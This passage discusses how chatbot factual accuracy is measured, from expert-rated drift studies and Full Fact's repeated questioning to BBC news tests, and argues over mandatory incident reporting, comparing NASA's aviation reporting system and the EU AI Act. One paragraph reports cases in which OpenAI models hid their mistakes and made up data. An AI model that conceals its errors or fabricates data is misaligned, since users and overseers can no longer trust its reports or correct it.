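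*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a chatbot's answer and a reference answer written by experts, whereas engineers usually use the word for a change in performance over time. Forty-seven volunteers rated ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions on a scale from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (a perfect match). The deviation from the reference, calculated as (5 − rating)/4, averaged 47% for Claude, 49% for Gemini and 78–81% for the other eight.

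These figures are not error rates, because a correct answer that differs from the reference can get a low rating, and the questions covered programming and conversation as well as facts. The researchers treat their results, from December 2025 to February 2026, as a single snapshot, so the study provides no evidence on whether any chatbot became more or less accurate.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They then graded by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

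Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, which could mislead someone about their rights. A few answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

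Asking the same questions in every test makes changes in the results easier to interpret. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that the BBC's first test of news answers, in December 2024, used 100 questions and had 45 of the BBC's own journalists grade the answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that the 2025 test covered more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Part of the improvement between the two tests may come from the different questions and graders.

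Because answers are sampled randomly, a model's answer to the same question can change even if the model hasn't. If a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, it will be wrong on a Sunday and right on the Monday 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Asking the question 20 times each day would help distinguish random variation from a real change. Daily repetition also adds little to an estimate of the overall error rate, because ten weeks of answers still cover only 22 questions.

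Publishing a correction doesn't reliably fix chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it published articles about them.

### Reporting incidents

In American aviation, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which have their own mandatory reports. NASA can use the reports it receives to warn airlines about a confusing chart or instrument before it causes a crash.

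AI has nothing comparable for factual errors. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely mainly on news reports. They record what happened, who was harmed and which company was involved. They usually lack the exact question, the model version and the search results, which an engineer would need to reproduce the failure. They also don't record how often people used the system without trouble. If a nurse notices a wrong dose in time, the error will probably not appear in either database, although a report of it could prevent an overdose elsewhere.

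Developers have started to report some failures themselves. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases OpenAI published in September 2026 in which its models hid mistakes and made up data. OpenAI also set out how it would report such incidents in future, but the scheme is voluntary, so the company still decides which failures to publish.

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that many organisations use the same model. If it confuses hydroxyzine with hydralazine in one hospital, it may do so in every hospital that uses it, and the first report could warn the rest. Without a requirement to report, developers may keep quiet, since anything they publish could help someone sue them.

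The main argument against requiring companies to report factual errors is that the errors are too common. A service that gave 200,000 answers a month and got 0.5% wrong would have to file 1,000 reports a month, most of them trivial. The companies that looked hardest for errors would report the most and seem the least reliable, which could discourage them from looking. Reports could also expose private conversations.

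A severity threshold would answer much of this objection. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, generally within 15 days of learning of them. This duty resembles mandatory accident reporting in aviation, but the Act creates no confidential system for reporting near misses.

A hospital could set up its own system for reporting a language model's errors. Nurses who caught a wrong dose would report the question, the answer and the model version, without fear of blame. The hospital could then estimate how many errors nurses miss by planting some in simulated shifts. If nurses report 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and 12 real ones over the same period, the total number of real errors is probably about 20, provided that nurses are as alert on the ward as in the simulation.
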